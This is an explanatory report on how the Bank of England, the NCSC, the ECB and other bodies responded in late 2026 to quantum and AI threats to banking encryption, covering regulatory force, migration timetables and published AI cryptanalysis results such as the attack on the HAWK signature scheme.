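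The word "exploit" slightly favours the first meaning, because the committee used it elsewhere for attacks on ordinary software. The structure of the sentence favours the second, because it presents AI alongside the quantum computer as another way to defeat the same public-key methods. A quantum computer would do that by solving the underlying problem. Bailey's comments that day, which the Financial Times reported, also point to the second meaning, since he linked the danger to advances in AI mathematics. But the committee did not make that link in its agreed text, and it may have chosen words broad enough to cover both meanings.

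The FPC proposed post-quantum encryption as the remedy for both the quantum and AI threats, but it suits the quantum threat best. How well it fits the AI threat depends on what the Bank meant. Post-quantum methods do not rely on factoring, so they would protect a bank if AI found a fast way to factor on ordinary computers, but not if AI found a practical attack on lattices. If the danger is bugs, replacing the encryption could increase it for a while, because people have had less time to find the mistakes in new programs.

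### Did anyone at the Bank say "months"?

Some of the FPC's phrases about timing sound alarming out of context. It described public-key cryptography as facing the "principal near-term threat" and called the change to new methods the "immediate financial stability priority". In the summary, however, it placed the quantum danger "further ahead" and told firms to speed up their "long-term preparations".

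The two terms are consistent if "near-term" refers to which encryption would fail first, since quantum computers threaten public-key methods much more than AES. "Immediate" describes the priority, much as the NSA's "immediately" did a few days later. Neither word refers to when an attack will arrive.

The dates in the Record also suggest that the committee did not expect forged payments by the spring. It started from the NCSC's timetable, which runs to 2035, and asked only that the most important firms stay ahead of it. If it had expected forged payments that soon, it would have asked banks which services they could keep running without public-key cryptography.

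The FPC Record doesn't mention an attack within months, but that is weak evidence of what individual officials believed. Officials who privately feared such an attack would have a strong reason not to announce it. The FPC says the harm comes partly from a loss of confidence, and a central bank could cause that loss by itself if it told the public to expect forged payments. The omission is good evidence of what officials endorsed, and the Record contains no endorsement of the timescale that newspapers printed two days later.

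The order of events also shows that the Bank was not responding to the Guardian, whose story came out on Saturday 28 November. The FPC met nine days before the story appeared, and six days before Aaronson's post about "bombshells". Cailian Press had a summary of the Bank's report online at 00:53 on 27 November in China, when it was still Thursday afternoon in London.

Of the two, the Bank was the source only of the priority, which it justified mainly by the threat from a machine that nobody has built yet. Readers who saw both that weekend could easily have concluded that a central bank was preparing for an attack within months.

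### Did the Bank know of a discovery?

In its Record, the FPC described no new method of attack and did not mention any information from AI companies about encryption. It could have decided from the news alone to include AI among the threats to encryption, because the weakness in HAWK, the factoring of the 896-bit number and OpenAI's mathematical results were all public by 19 November.

The Bank could have received a private warning through several channels before the meeting, but nothing in the Record shows that it did. In July it had launched the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, where systemically important firms with access to frontier models share their experiences with the Bank, the Treasury and the NCSC. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that works most closely with the NSA. Some cryptographers had also seen Anthropic's lattice paper before its publication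 on 30 November.

The Record mentions no discovery, but that does not settle the matter either. The Bank of England Act allows the FPC to withhold information if it thinks publication would be against the public interest, and a flaw in the encryption that banks use would be an obvious candidate. The committee is also an unlikely source of technical evidence, because its members are central bankers, regulators and people with experience of finance. They relied on the NCSC for the technical timetable.

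Few institutions know more than the Bank about what would happen to British payments if signatures stopped working, so its view that this could threaten the whole system should be taken seriously. But the FPC offered no evidence of its own about whether anyone can break the signatures, so people are wrong to cite the Bank in support of the rumours about AI labs.

### What changed after 26 November

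Early on 30 November, before Anthropic published its lattice paper, Clancy (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security* that the Bank had stressed the need for speed at a meeting with the industry. The stated subject was quantum security, as in the Financial Stability Report.

The next day, Braddick told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that regulators were concerned about recent developments in cryptographic research and what they meant for financial institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026). According to the same article, she also said that banks and insurers should have contingency plans in case weaknesses appear in their encryption. Business Quarter paraphrases Braddick rather than quoting her, so the exact strength of her language is uncertain. The paraphrase includes no date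 for a possible attack and no claim that anyone had broken a system now in use.

On 26 November the FPC was thinking mainly about a computer that somebody might build, but by 1 December Braddick was talking about research that people had already done. Anthropic had published four papers by then, including the one on lattices. Her reported words don't show whether her concern came from those papers alone or whether she also knew something about the discoveries that the US government announced a day later.

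On the same day, the NCSC judged that the lattice result posed no practical threat to the new standards, and it did not change its timetable. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, told organisations to budget for the work in their business plans.

The PRA wanted contingency plans for a danger that the NCSC considered impractical. Such plans are still useful because an orderly migration assumes that the old encryption will last until firms have replaced it and that the new encryption will last after that. The FPC's November Record concerned the first assumption. Anthropic's paper raised a question about the second, though it did not make an attack feasible. A bank with only a migration plan would be unprepared if either assumption failed. A contingency plan could cover both cases, for example by setting out which services to suspend, how to confirm large payments by other means,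 and how to change encryption again soon after the first change. The NCSC also emphasized cryptographic agility, the ability to swap encryption methods without redesigning the system, which would make a second change much easier.

On Wednesday 2 December the Bank told lenders they needed to move to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible. The message became public on Friday through a Reuters report, which PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026) summarizes. The NSA made its announcement on the same Wednesday. Braddick had told MPs that senior bankers and regulators would also hold the first meeting of the Bank's new Systemic Resilience Council that day. The Bank may have been reacting to the NSA's announcement, or it may have already planned to raise the subject at the meeting.

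The Bank's instruction to move "as soon as possible" is stronger than the FPC's November request for an "orderly" transition, though it does not necessarily mean the Bank believed an attack was close. An orderly transition leaves time to test each change before making the next, so a bank that has to move as soon as possible must decide how much of that testing it can safely give up.

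## What did the Bank of England ask financial firms to do?

The Bank of England made five requests about encryption that became public between 26 November and 4 December 2026. It asked financial firms to make replacing older encryption a priority, and asked systemically important firms to move faster than the national timetable. It stressed speed at an industry roundtable, urged firms to make contingency plans, and then told lenders at a meeting of chief executives to go faster. None of these requests is a legal requirement, and the Bank published no new deadline with them. But banks already have a legal duty to keep important services running when technology fails, and a supervisor could rely on that duty against a bank that ignored the problem.

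### From a published priority to a private meeting

The FPC made the first two requests in writing on 26 November. One was to prioritise encryption upgrades. According to Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026), the Bank's November report placed this work alongside other large investments firms have to make, including AI, tokenisation (recording assets such as bonds as digital tokens) and keeping critical services available in a severe disruption. These projects compete for the same money and often for the same engineers, so even a bank that agrees with the FPC has to decide which of them to delay.

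In its other written request, the committee asked systemically important firms to move faster than the national timetable, which ends in 2035. It did not say how much faster, so a large bank that finished in 2034 could claim to have complied.

The Bank made its third request at an industry roundtable, where it emphasised the need for speed. Clancy reported on the roundtable on 30 November, but it may have taken place some days earlier. The roundtable had no formal standing, although firms tend to listen carefully when their supervisor repeats in person what it has just published.

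Katharine Braddick, who runs the PRA, made the fourth on 1 December, when she told MPs that banks and insurers should have contingency plans. Press accounts differ on whether the plans are for responding to a failure of encryption or preventing one. Business Quarter describes them as preparation for weaknesses in encryption. A Reuters report, carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn*, describes plans "to protect encryption systems from rapid advances in artificial intelligence". The word "contingency" fits Business Quarter's account better. If that is what Braddick meant, a bank could not satisfy her just by speeding up its migration.

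The fifth request is the most urgent and the least well documented. On 2 December, at the first meeting of its new Systemic Resilience Council, the Bank told lenders to move faster. Reuters reported this two days later, citing two people. *Regulators tell lenders to speed up quantum protection for borrower data* (Sexton, 2026) says they had knowledge of the talks, while Business Quarter says they were briefed on the discussions, so they may not have attended the meeting.

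Other outlets then paraphrased Reuters differently. Sexton wrote that lenders "need to shift faster", PYMNTS wrote "as soon as possible", and The News International's *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (2026) used "immediately". The difference matters because any bank can move faster than it does now, but none can replace its encryption immediately. None of the three quotes anyone at the meeting. The Bank referred Reuters to a statement about keeping the sector "resilient and responsive to rapidly advancing technology", which Sexton quotes, but it neither confirms nor denies the message.

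The Bank probably did ask firms at the meeting to move quickly, since that matches everything it had said in public that week. It is not known how strongly the Bank put this or whether it mentioned a date in private.

### What the Systemic Resilience Council can do

The Bank outlined its plans for the council in the November report. Sexton describes it as a body for dealing with cyber threats powered by AI. Business Quarter describes its purpose more broadly, as coordinating the industry's response to risks that affect the whole financial system. Its members include regulators and senior people from financial institutions and infrastructure providers. One of Reuters' two sources said the chief executives of major banks and market infrastructure firms attended the first meeting.

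According to Business Quarter, the council will help to set shared priorities for resilience. It cannot make rules for banks and insurers. Parliament gave that power to the PRA, and the Bank's Prudential Regulation Committee makes the PRA's most important decisions. The Bank cannot hand the power to a council that includes the banks.

The council could still be useful, because much of this work is difficult for one firm to do alone. Suppose a bank starts signing its payment instructions with a post-quantum method. If the receiving bank's software cannot check the new signatures, the first bank has to keep using the old ones as well, and a forger can still attack those. Neither bank gains much until both have changed. If all the large banks agreed on a date to switch, that would solve this problem even if the date had no legal force. Chief executives can also commit money on the spot, which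 heads of security usually cannot.

But an agreement among the largest firms would leave out many of the banks they exchange payments with. A small lender that was not at the meeting would have to learn the date from its payment network or software supplier.

An older group, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), does similar work at a more technical level. In it, firms and the financial authorities develop common guidance and practice for disruptions. CMORG issued guidance on post-quantum cryptography in 2025, which mainly advised firms to prepare by finding out where they use vulnerable encryption, deciding what to replace first and talking to their suppliers. CMORG's guidance is voluntary and is neither a rule nor a supervisory expectation. A bank that followed the 2025 guidance would already have begun this work when the FPC made it a priority.

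### Is the deadline the start of 2031 or the end?

The FPC measured its request against the timetable of the National Cyber Security Centre, so a bank needs to know what that timetable is. The NCSC published it on 20 March 2025, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) sets out its three milestones:

- By 2028, an organisation should have defined its goals, found and assessed the systems that need to change, and made an initial plan.
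- By 2031, it should have completed its early, highest-priority migration work.
- By 2035, it should have migrated all its systems, services and products.

Press reports interpreted these years differently. Business Quarter gave the first two milestones as the end of 2028 and the end of 2031. CFi.CN, a Chinese financial news site, wrote that the NCSC wanted plans by the end of 2027 and the migration finished before 2031.

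The disagreement arises mainly because some people read "by 2031" as "before 2031 begins" and others as "before 2031 ends". The NCSC clarified the middle milestone on 2 December, when it told organisations to aim to finish their highest-priority actions by 1 January 2031. Business Quarter's article is consistent with this later on, where it mentions work "ahead of January 2031", at least eleven months before the date in its summary of the timetable.

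If the NCSC uses "by" consistently, plans are due by 1 January 2028 and the whole migration by 1 January 2035. Both dates are inferred, because the December statement fixed only the 2031 deadline. On this reading, CFi.CN is right about the plans. It is wrong about 2031, because only the most important work is due by then and organisations have another four years for the rest. The ambiguity matters most for the plans. In early December 2026, a bank that had not yet started had less than 13 months to produce one if the deadline is the start of 2028, and almost 25 if it is the end of that year. The earlier date is safer to assume for a large bank, which the FPC wants to be early in any case.

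Sexton writes that firms should "move critical systems by 2031". The NCSC's wording leaves each organisation to decide which of its work has the highest priority, so the 2031 milestone doesn't necessarily cover everything a bank depends on, though many people would read it that way. Two similar banks could both meet it after replacing very different amounts of encryption.

### What the NCSC repeated in December

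On 1 December, the NCSC told organisations to continue on the existing timelines, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. On 2 December, after the US advisory, it called for "urgent action in line with NCSC timelines". On 3 December, it published *Cryptographic agility* (NCSC, 2026), a blog post that begins from the observation that cryptography "is developing more quickly than we are used to".

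The second day's statement was more urgent in tone than the first day's, but the dates stayed the same. According to KBY Technologies, the second statement told organisations to adopt the NCSC's recommended post-quantum settings for TLS and to find out what their cloud providers are planning.

The government took the same position. On 3 December a spokesperson for Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the NCSC had been "ahead of this risk", and Reuters again gave 2031 and 2035 as the target dates. Business Quarter confirmed on 5 December that nobody had published a replacement timetable or a revised statutory deadline. There was no statutory deadline to revise. The NCSC gives advice and cannot penalise a bank that does not take it.

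By 4 December the Bank had reportedly told lenders to speed up, while the NCSC had told everyone to keep to the schedule. These messages do not contradict each other, because the NCSC was addressing the whole economy and the Bank was addressing firms whose failure would do unusual damage. But the only dates a bank's board could find were those in the schedule, and the Bank wanted lenders to finish sooner.

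### Which firms and suppliers are covered?

Each request had a slightly different audience. The FPC called on systemically important firms to move early. The PRA publishes a list of banks it considers systemically important when setting their capital, but that list wouldn't include clearing houses or payment processors, which can be just as hard to replace. Braddick addressed banks and insurers in general. The people reported to be at the council were from major banks and market infrastructures.

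The work will probably reach further than that. According to both Sexton and The News International, Reuters expected it to cover market infrastructures, retail and wholesale lenders, and essential suppliers such as cloud companies.

The NCSC wrote its timetable mainly for large organisations, operators of critical national infrastructure and companies with custom-built technology. It expects smaller businesses to receive the change "seamlessly" when their suppliers update their products. A small building society that rents its banking software may have few systems of its own to replace. It still has to ask its supplier when the change is coming, and it has little leverage if the supplier doesn't plan to make it until 2034.

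Market infrastructures can impose technical conditions on others. A payment network, for example, can refuse connections from members that use outdated encryption. The Bank supervises these infrastructures directly, and in the foreword to its *FMI annual report 2025-26* (2026), Sarah Breeden wrote that resilience "must extend beyond individual firms to the system as a whole". The Bank also operates CHAPS, the UK's system for large payments, and sets the conditions that banks must meet to use it. It could make part of the migration compulsory without a new regulation by changing those conditions. The change would cover only the connection to CHAPS, but every bank that wanted to stay connected would have to comply.

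### How binding are the requests?

The Bank and its committees have several ways to tell firms what they want, and these differ greatly in legal force.

| Form | Who has to act | What follows if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| FPC direction | The PRA or the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), using one of a few specified powers | The regulator is in breach of a legal duty |
| FPC recommendation to the PRA or FCA | The regulator | It has to explain why |
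| FPC recommendation to anyone else | Whoever receives it | Nothing in law |
| PRA rule | The firms it applies to | The PRA can fine them, censure them publicly or restrict their business |
| Supervisory expectation | The firms the PRA addresses | Supervisors can ask for reasons, and may conclude that the firm has broken an underlying rule |
| Request in a meeting | Nobody, in law | Supervisors may raise it again |

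The FPC cannot give orders to a particular bank. Bennett, Coppins and colleagues explain in *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* that Parliament set it up after the global financial crisis to find and reduce risks to the system as a whole, so it works through the regulators that supervise individual firms. Its powers of direction cover matters such as bank capital and mortgage lending, and would not let it choose a bank's encryption. According to the Bank of England's *Financial stability strategy*, the FPC can also make "comply or explain" recommendations to the two regulators, which would be the natural way to ask for a rule on encryption.

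In November the FPC published a judgement instead of using that power. A judgement has less legal force than any formal recommendation. Braddick's call for contingency plans carries more weight in practice because the PRA supervises the firms she was talking about. Her call is close to a supervisory expectation, but the PRA normally sets those out in a published statement or a letter to firms, where a bank can see exactly what it has to show. The messages at the roundtable and the council were requests made in meetings.

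So the PRA could not fine a bank simply for ignoring any of the five requests, but supervisors have other ways to put pressure on it. They meet the largest banks throughout the year and can ask to see a migration plan, with dates, at any of those meetings. They can also order a bank to pay for an independent expert to review its technology. A supervisor could make a vague request to go faster quite specific by telling a bank that its plan was two years behind those of its competitors.

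### Rules that already apply to encryption

The PRA's rules on operational resilience took effect in March 2022, and the FCA has similar ones. A firm must identify its important business services, meaning those whose interruption could seriously harm customers, the firm or the financial system. For each service, it must set an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption it can allow. It must then map the people, technology and suppliers behind the service and test whether it could stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in such scenarios.

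These rules apply to encryption even though they don't specify an algorithm. A bank that lists payments as an important service has to map what a payment depends on, including the certificates on its servers, the keys on its customers' phones and the signatures on its instructions to other banks. A map that leaves these out is incomplete whether or not RSA is broken.

The requirement to test raises the question of whether a public-key method could plausibly fail suddenly. Until recently a bank could reasonably have said no, but the US government's announcement on 2 December made that answer much harder to defend. The same government sees no immediate and widespread threat, but firms test for floods and power cuts that they do not expect this year, and Braddick's request implies that the PRA wants them to prepare for such a failure too.

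The test could be unpleasant, because several of a bank's fallbacks may fail together. The Bank of England (2024) explained in a paper on operational resilience that the FPC concentrates on disruption across the system because rules for individual firms can miss it. For example, a bank may have a sensible plan to send urgent payments through a competitor, but the plan is useless if an encryption failure means the competitor cannot trust its own digital signatures either.

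Another limit of the resilience rules is that they cover interruptions, which "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks do not cause. A bank could stay within every impact tolerance while someone collected its customers' records. Data protection law covers this problem better. It requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art, and gives encryption as an example. As post-quantum key exchange becomes normal on the web, a bank that still sends sensitive records without it will find it harder to argue that its security is state of the art.

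General rules like these can lead to large penalties. In 2022 the PRA and the FCA fined TSB £48.65 million after a move to a new computer system in 2018 left customers unable to use their accounts. No rule specified how TSB should move its data. The regulators relied on broad requirements to manage risk and outsourcing properly. They could use similar requirements against a bank that neglected its encryption and then suffered a loss, or against one that replaced its encryption carelessly.

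### Reaching the cloud companies

A bank remains responsible for services it pays another company to run. The PRA expects banks to consider encryption and the control of keys when they give data to a supplier, so a bank that is asked about its migration cannot just say that its cloud provider handles it. But the provider decides when to change its own systems.

Regulators can deal with some of these suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if a failure in its services could threaten financial stability or confidence in the UK financial system. Under rules that took effect in January 2025, a designated supplier must manage its technology and cyber risks, map the resources behind its critical services, control changes to its systems and test its ability to continue in a disruption. Like the banks' own rules, these do not list approved algorithms, but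 a supplier could hardly meet them without knowing where it uses RSA.

The regime covers only the services that Treasury-designated suppliers provide to the financial sector. With other suppliers, firms depend on contracts. A large bank can write a migration date into its next agreement with a software company, but a small one usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms.

### Would a binding deadline help?

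On 4 December the chair of Parliament's technology committee called for urgent regulation because of the threat AI could pose to encryption, according to Politics Home's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026). The PRA could make a rule for banks without waiting for a new law. It normally consults the public first, which takes months, but it can skip this step if the delay would endanger the firms it supervises.

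A rule would help most with coordination. A bank that moves early pays for the work and must still support the old encryption methods for everyone who has not moved, so each bank has a reason to wait for the others. A common legal deadline would remove that reason. Smaller banks could also cite the deadline to a supplier that is reluctant to change.

The argument against such a rule is that the PRA would struggle to decide what to require. The government has not disclosed which encryption is weak, so the PRA would have to set a date for replacing all of it or guess which parts matter most. If the rule named the approved replacements, banks could be legally required to install a method that cryptographers no longer trusted after a later discovery about lattices. The PRA could avoid this by requiring banks to have a tested plan and be able to change methods quickly, while leaving the choice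 of algorithm to NCSC guidance. Supervisors could enforce these requirements much sooner than a full migration, because banks could meet them before every supplier and counterparty was ready.

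## What have other central banks and international bodies said?

Like the Bank of England, the European Central Bank (ECB) urged banks to replace their encryption in 2026. In a July letter, it told the largest banks in the euro area to start immediately, and in December it was reportedly preparing a second letter. The ECB gave quantum computers as the reason. It was also worried about AI, but mainly because AI helps attackers find mistakes in software. The Bank of England seems to have gone further than its counterparts by naming AI as a possible way to defeat public-key cryptography, though only in one ambiguous clause.

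This comparison does not cover statements since October 2026 by the US Federal Reserve, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Financial Stability Board, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority or the central banks of Canada, Australia, Japan and India, so any of them may have issued a similar warning.

### The ECB's two letters

The July letter came from Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, and was mainly about AI-assisted hacking. According to Euronews (2026), the ECB wanted banks to plan how to fix software flaws faster, use AI to monitor their own systems and check their technology suppliers more closely. The plans were due by 31 October, according to the Austrian regulator FMA's *ECB urges banks to draw up action plans addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026). The ECB would then discuss each plan with the bank and compare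 it with the others. To free up time for this work, the ECB postponed its annual IT questionnaire from September to February 2027.

Buch (2026) discussed encryption at the end, writing that adopting post-quantum cryptography might take longer but "must start now". She promised a separate letter about the danger from quantum computing.

On 4 December the Greek financial site Sofokleousin, in *ΕΚΤ: Συναγερμός στις ευρωπαϊκές τράπεζες για την κρυπτογράφηση* (2026), relayed a Financial Times report that the ECB was about to write to the largest banks, asking for specific evidence of their progress on new encryption and pressing them to speed up. The ECB had been planning to write about encryption for at least five months, so the letter did not begin as a response to the AI companies' discoveries, though the NSA's announcement on 2 December may have affected its timing or tone.

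The main reason for concern in the Greek account is that future quantum computers could get past today's encryption, and the second is that AI is getting better at finding weaknesses in software. These reasons also suggest that the concern was not AI codebreaking. But Sofokleousin cites AI and quantum computing together in its first paragraph, so anyone who read only that paragraph would probably misunderstand what the ECB feared. The headline could also mislead readers about the cost, because it mentions European banks and then a bill of up to $25 billion. The Boston Consulting Group's estimate covers banks worldwide and assumes a compressed timetable.

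In a speech in Bali in September, Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, said that quantum computing could be widely available by 2030, according to Jornal Económico's *BCE adverte que o risco quântico para a criptografia é uma realidade* (2026). Small quantum computers already exist and pose no danger to RSA, so he did not necessarily mean that one would break it by then. If he did, he was much more pessimistic than most experts in the 2024 survey on when such a machine might arrive.

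EU law is more specific about encryption than the UK's general rules on resilience. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to monitor how new technology could affect their security. Auer and colleagues note that it also requires an inventory of certificates. The act's detailed rules require a firm's encryption policy to provide for changing methods when cryptanalysis advances, whether the advance comes from a quantum computer, an AI model or a mathematician. An ECB supervisor could therefore ask a bank how it would cope with a sudden break in RSA, and would not have to show that such a break is likely.

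Many banks might struggle to answer. Walker (2026) reports in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's latest annual review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. These figures cover technology in general, not encryption specifically, but a bank that cannot keep track of its ordinary software is unlikely to have a complete list of its certificates.

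### AI as a tool for hackers

Much of the official concern about AI in 2026 goes back to April, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Days later, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned bank chief executives to discuss the cyber risks (Tronco, 2026, *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*). In late May, US regulators still had no formal expectations about AI and cyber risk (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*).

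The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's whole financial system, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June. It published a formal warning on 7 July, the same day as Buch's letter. In the press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the ESRB discusses the speed, scale and sophistication of cyberattacks and asks authorities to reflect these risks in their supervision. A warning has less force than an ESRB recommendation, because authorities must either follow a recommendation or explain why they have not. The accompanying report, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), has sections on the faster discovery of flaws, the shrinking time defenders have to respond and the weaknesses many firms share, but none on codebreaking.

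Spain's central bank, the Banco de España (2026), explicitly separated AI from encryption in its first financial stability report of the year. It treated Claude Mythos as a source of operational risk and discussed cryptography under quantum computing, which it thought might eventually matter even more than AI for cyber security. This separation became harder to defend in July, when Anthropic reported the weakness in HAWK.

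The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* came out after that result and after OpenAI's mathematical papers. It included a special feature on AI and cyber risk, *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026). The warning Tronco takes from the *Review* is still about AI making cyberattacks larger, faster and more sophisticated. She calls quantum computing a separate, longer-term concern.

Morina (2026) reports in *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* that in October central banks were also monitoring a global cyber threat, and security agencies told organisations to update their systems at once or take them offline. This advice would be of little use if RSA failed, because a bank could not stay offline until it had replaced RSA everywhere.

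Hacking and codebreaking could have the same result for customers, though, if banks had to stop payments. In a survey published on 1 December, which Tronco cites, 25 central banks considered what would happen if their country's biggest payment provider failed for a day. More than 70% thought this would endanger financial stability to a significant or critical degree, and 92% reported that people could not pay offline, or could do so only through limited or proprietary systems. One of the survey's two publishers, Giesecke+Devrient, sells payment technology and so has an interest in the finding. If public-key cryptography failed, cash would still work, but offline payments would be a weaker fallback because a card or phone that cannot contact the bank often relies on a digital signature to prove that it is genuine.

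### What the earlier plans assumed

The G7 Cyber Expert Group's roadmap of 13 January 2026, *Advancing a Coordinated Roadmap for the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was the closest thing to a common international position on encryption before November. The group advises the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors. The US Treasury and the Bank of England chaired it in 2024, so the Bank was familiar with the thinking behind the transition it later tried to speed up.

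The roadmap has six phases, which can overlap. A firm first briefs its executives, assigns roles and maps its critical systems. It then lists the encryption it uses and the suppliers it depends on. In the third phase, it assesses the risks and writes separate plans for critical and less critical functions. In the fourth, it replaces its encryption, starting with the priorities. In the fifth, it runs tests, including exercises with other firms. In the last phase, it keeps checking its systems and adopts new standards. Public authorities also have tasks, such as monitoring progress and removing obstacles.

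The group suggested 2035 as a general target for the sector and 2030 to 2032 as a possible period for the most critical systems. It chose 2035 partly because guidance in several countries already used that year, so the matching dates in the NCSC's timetable and the G7 roadmap are not independent estimates. The group also considered expert opinion, forecasts by some makers of quantum computers and the time that a safe transition takes. It called the dates non-authoritative, largely left firms to decide which of their systems were critical, and stated that the roadmap "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations".

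The BIS paper of July 2025, which represents its authors' views and not necessarily those of the BIS, has a similar sequence of awareness, planning and execution. Auer and colleagues advised each institution to put one executive in charge, make an inventory, rank its data by sensitivity and by how long it must stay secret, write the new requirements into supplier contracts and start pilot projects early. Under their plan, central banks and supervisors would help the sector agree on algorithms, key sizes and a date for abandoning the old methods. They would also have to replace their own encryption, and several have begun to test replacements, most recently in the BIS's *Project Leap phase 2* (2025). Singapore's central bank advised financial firms in February 2024 to make inventories and work with their suppliers.

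All this advice assumed that the threat was a quantum computer. The G7 group expected one to arrive slowly enough for firms to adjust their pace to the "evolving quantum threat landscape", and said it might revise its timelines. A mathematical discovery that broke the encryption might come without warning.

Auer and colleagues cite one transition that began with a mathematical weakness. SHA-1, a method for computing short codes from data, came into use in 1995. Researchers found flaws in it in the early 2000s, but nobody carried out a practical attack until 2017, so its users had more than a decade of public warning. NIST retired SHA-1 in 2022 and set the end of 2030 as the final date for phasing it out, 13 years after the practical attack. If a company or a government finds an attack and keeps it secret, everyone else loses that warning.

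### Which recommendations still hold?

An inventory would be even more valuable in a sudden failure than in a gradual one. If the US government announced that the weakness was in RSA signatures, a bank with a complete inventory would already know which systems to deal with, instead of having to search for them first.

Cryptographic agility also remains good advice. Auer and colleagues recommend it partly as a response to "developments in cryptanalysis", wherever they come from. It means more software and hardware to maintain, more training and more complicated connections with other firms. It helps only if a sound replacement exists and the other party to the connection supports it.

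Another recommendation was defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that an attacker has to get through all of them. One possible layer is a pre-shared key, a secret that two parties exchange in advance. It would still work if every public-key method failed, and it is most practical within a closed payment network.

Hybrid encryption is the most disputed of the recommendations. A hybrid key exchange combines an older method with a post-quantum one, so an attacker has to break both. This is useful when nobody knows which of the two the next discovery will affect. Combining methods also works for signatures, but only if the recipient requires both signatures to be valid, because if either one is enough, a forger needs to break only the weaker.

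National authorities disagreed about hybrids before the events of November, as Auer and colleagues describe. The German and French cyber security agencies wanted organisations to use post-quantum methods only in hybrid form where possible. NIST allowed hybrids but considered them unnecessary, and the NSA did not require them for national security systems. The NSA argued that hybrids give programmers more chances to make mistakes and may prolong the transition. Both objections still stand, but Anthropic's lattice paper makes the German and French caution look more sensible than it did in 2025.

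Other parts of the plans would work less well. Ranking data by how long it must stay secret makes sense against "harvest now, decrypt later", but it does little to identify the signatures a bank needs to keep paying people. The G7 placed exercises with other firms in the fifth phase, after replacement has begun, and suggested that authorities might include quantum threats in their crisis exercises at the same point. Banks preparing for a sudden failure would do better to hold an exercise first, because it would show which payments they could still make safely with their current encryption.

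The main positions compare as follows.

| Body and date | Threat it had in mind | What it asked, and of whom | By when | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auer and colleagues, July 2025 | Quantum computers | Central banks, supervisors and firms: make inventories and migrate in stages | Start now | None |
| G7 Cyber Expert Group, January 2026 | Quantum computers | Firms and authorities: consider a six-phase migration | 2030–32 for critical systems, 2035 overall | None |
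| ECB, July 2026 | AI-assisted hacking | The euro area's largest banks: submit action plans | 31 October 2026 | The supervisor reviews every plan |
| ECB, letter in preparation in December 2026 | Mainly quantum computers | The euro area's largest banks: show progress on encryption and speed up | Faster than now | A supervisor's letter |
| Bank of England, November and December 2026 | Mainly quantum computers, with AI also named | UK firms: make replacement a priority and have contingency plans | No new date; the most important firms ahead of the NCSC timetable | Requests, backed by general rules on resilience |

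The firmest deadline in the table is for plans against hacking. The Bank of England described a wider range of threats than the ECB, but on encryption the ECB's new letter may be more effective than the Bank's requests, because a supervisor that asks all the largest banks for the same evidence can see which are behind. Katharine Braddick's call for contingency plans deals more directly with a sudden failure, but the PRA has not published what such a plan must contain or when a bank must have one.

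## Do the published AI results break the encryption that banks use?

No published AI result breaks the encryption that protects a modern banking connection. The closest results concern 1024-bit RSA keys, which are obsolete but may still be used in older bank equipment. The others affect a signature scheme that nobody had deployed, shortened versions of ciphers, or post-quantum methods for which the attack would require an impossibly large quantum computer. As of 5 December, there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in actual use, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026). Unpublished results may be more serious. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that day that each had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. They are keeping those weaknesses secret.

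### July: HAWK and a shortened AES

On 28 July Anthropic published two results from Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the cost of finding each at about $100,000, at the prices the company charges customers to use its models.

The first was an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as an additional post-quantum standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Mythos found the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in lattices. The attack halves the effective length of a HAWK key. For the smallest size, HAWK-256, it cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the model took a few hours on one server to recover working signing keys from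 two HAWK-256 public keys.

HAWK-256 was a challenge size meant only for testing attacks, and larger HAWK keys are still impractical to break. The designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but small keys were much of HAWK's appeal. They confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July (The Hacker News, 2026). No bank had to change anything, because HAWK was never a standard. The attack does not work against ML-KEM or ML-DSA. A separate team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 attacked HAWK with a different mathematical method, so Anthropic was not the only company whose model could do this sort of work.

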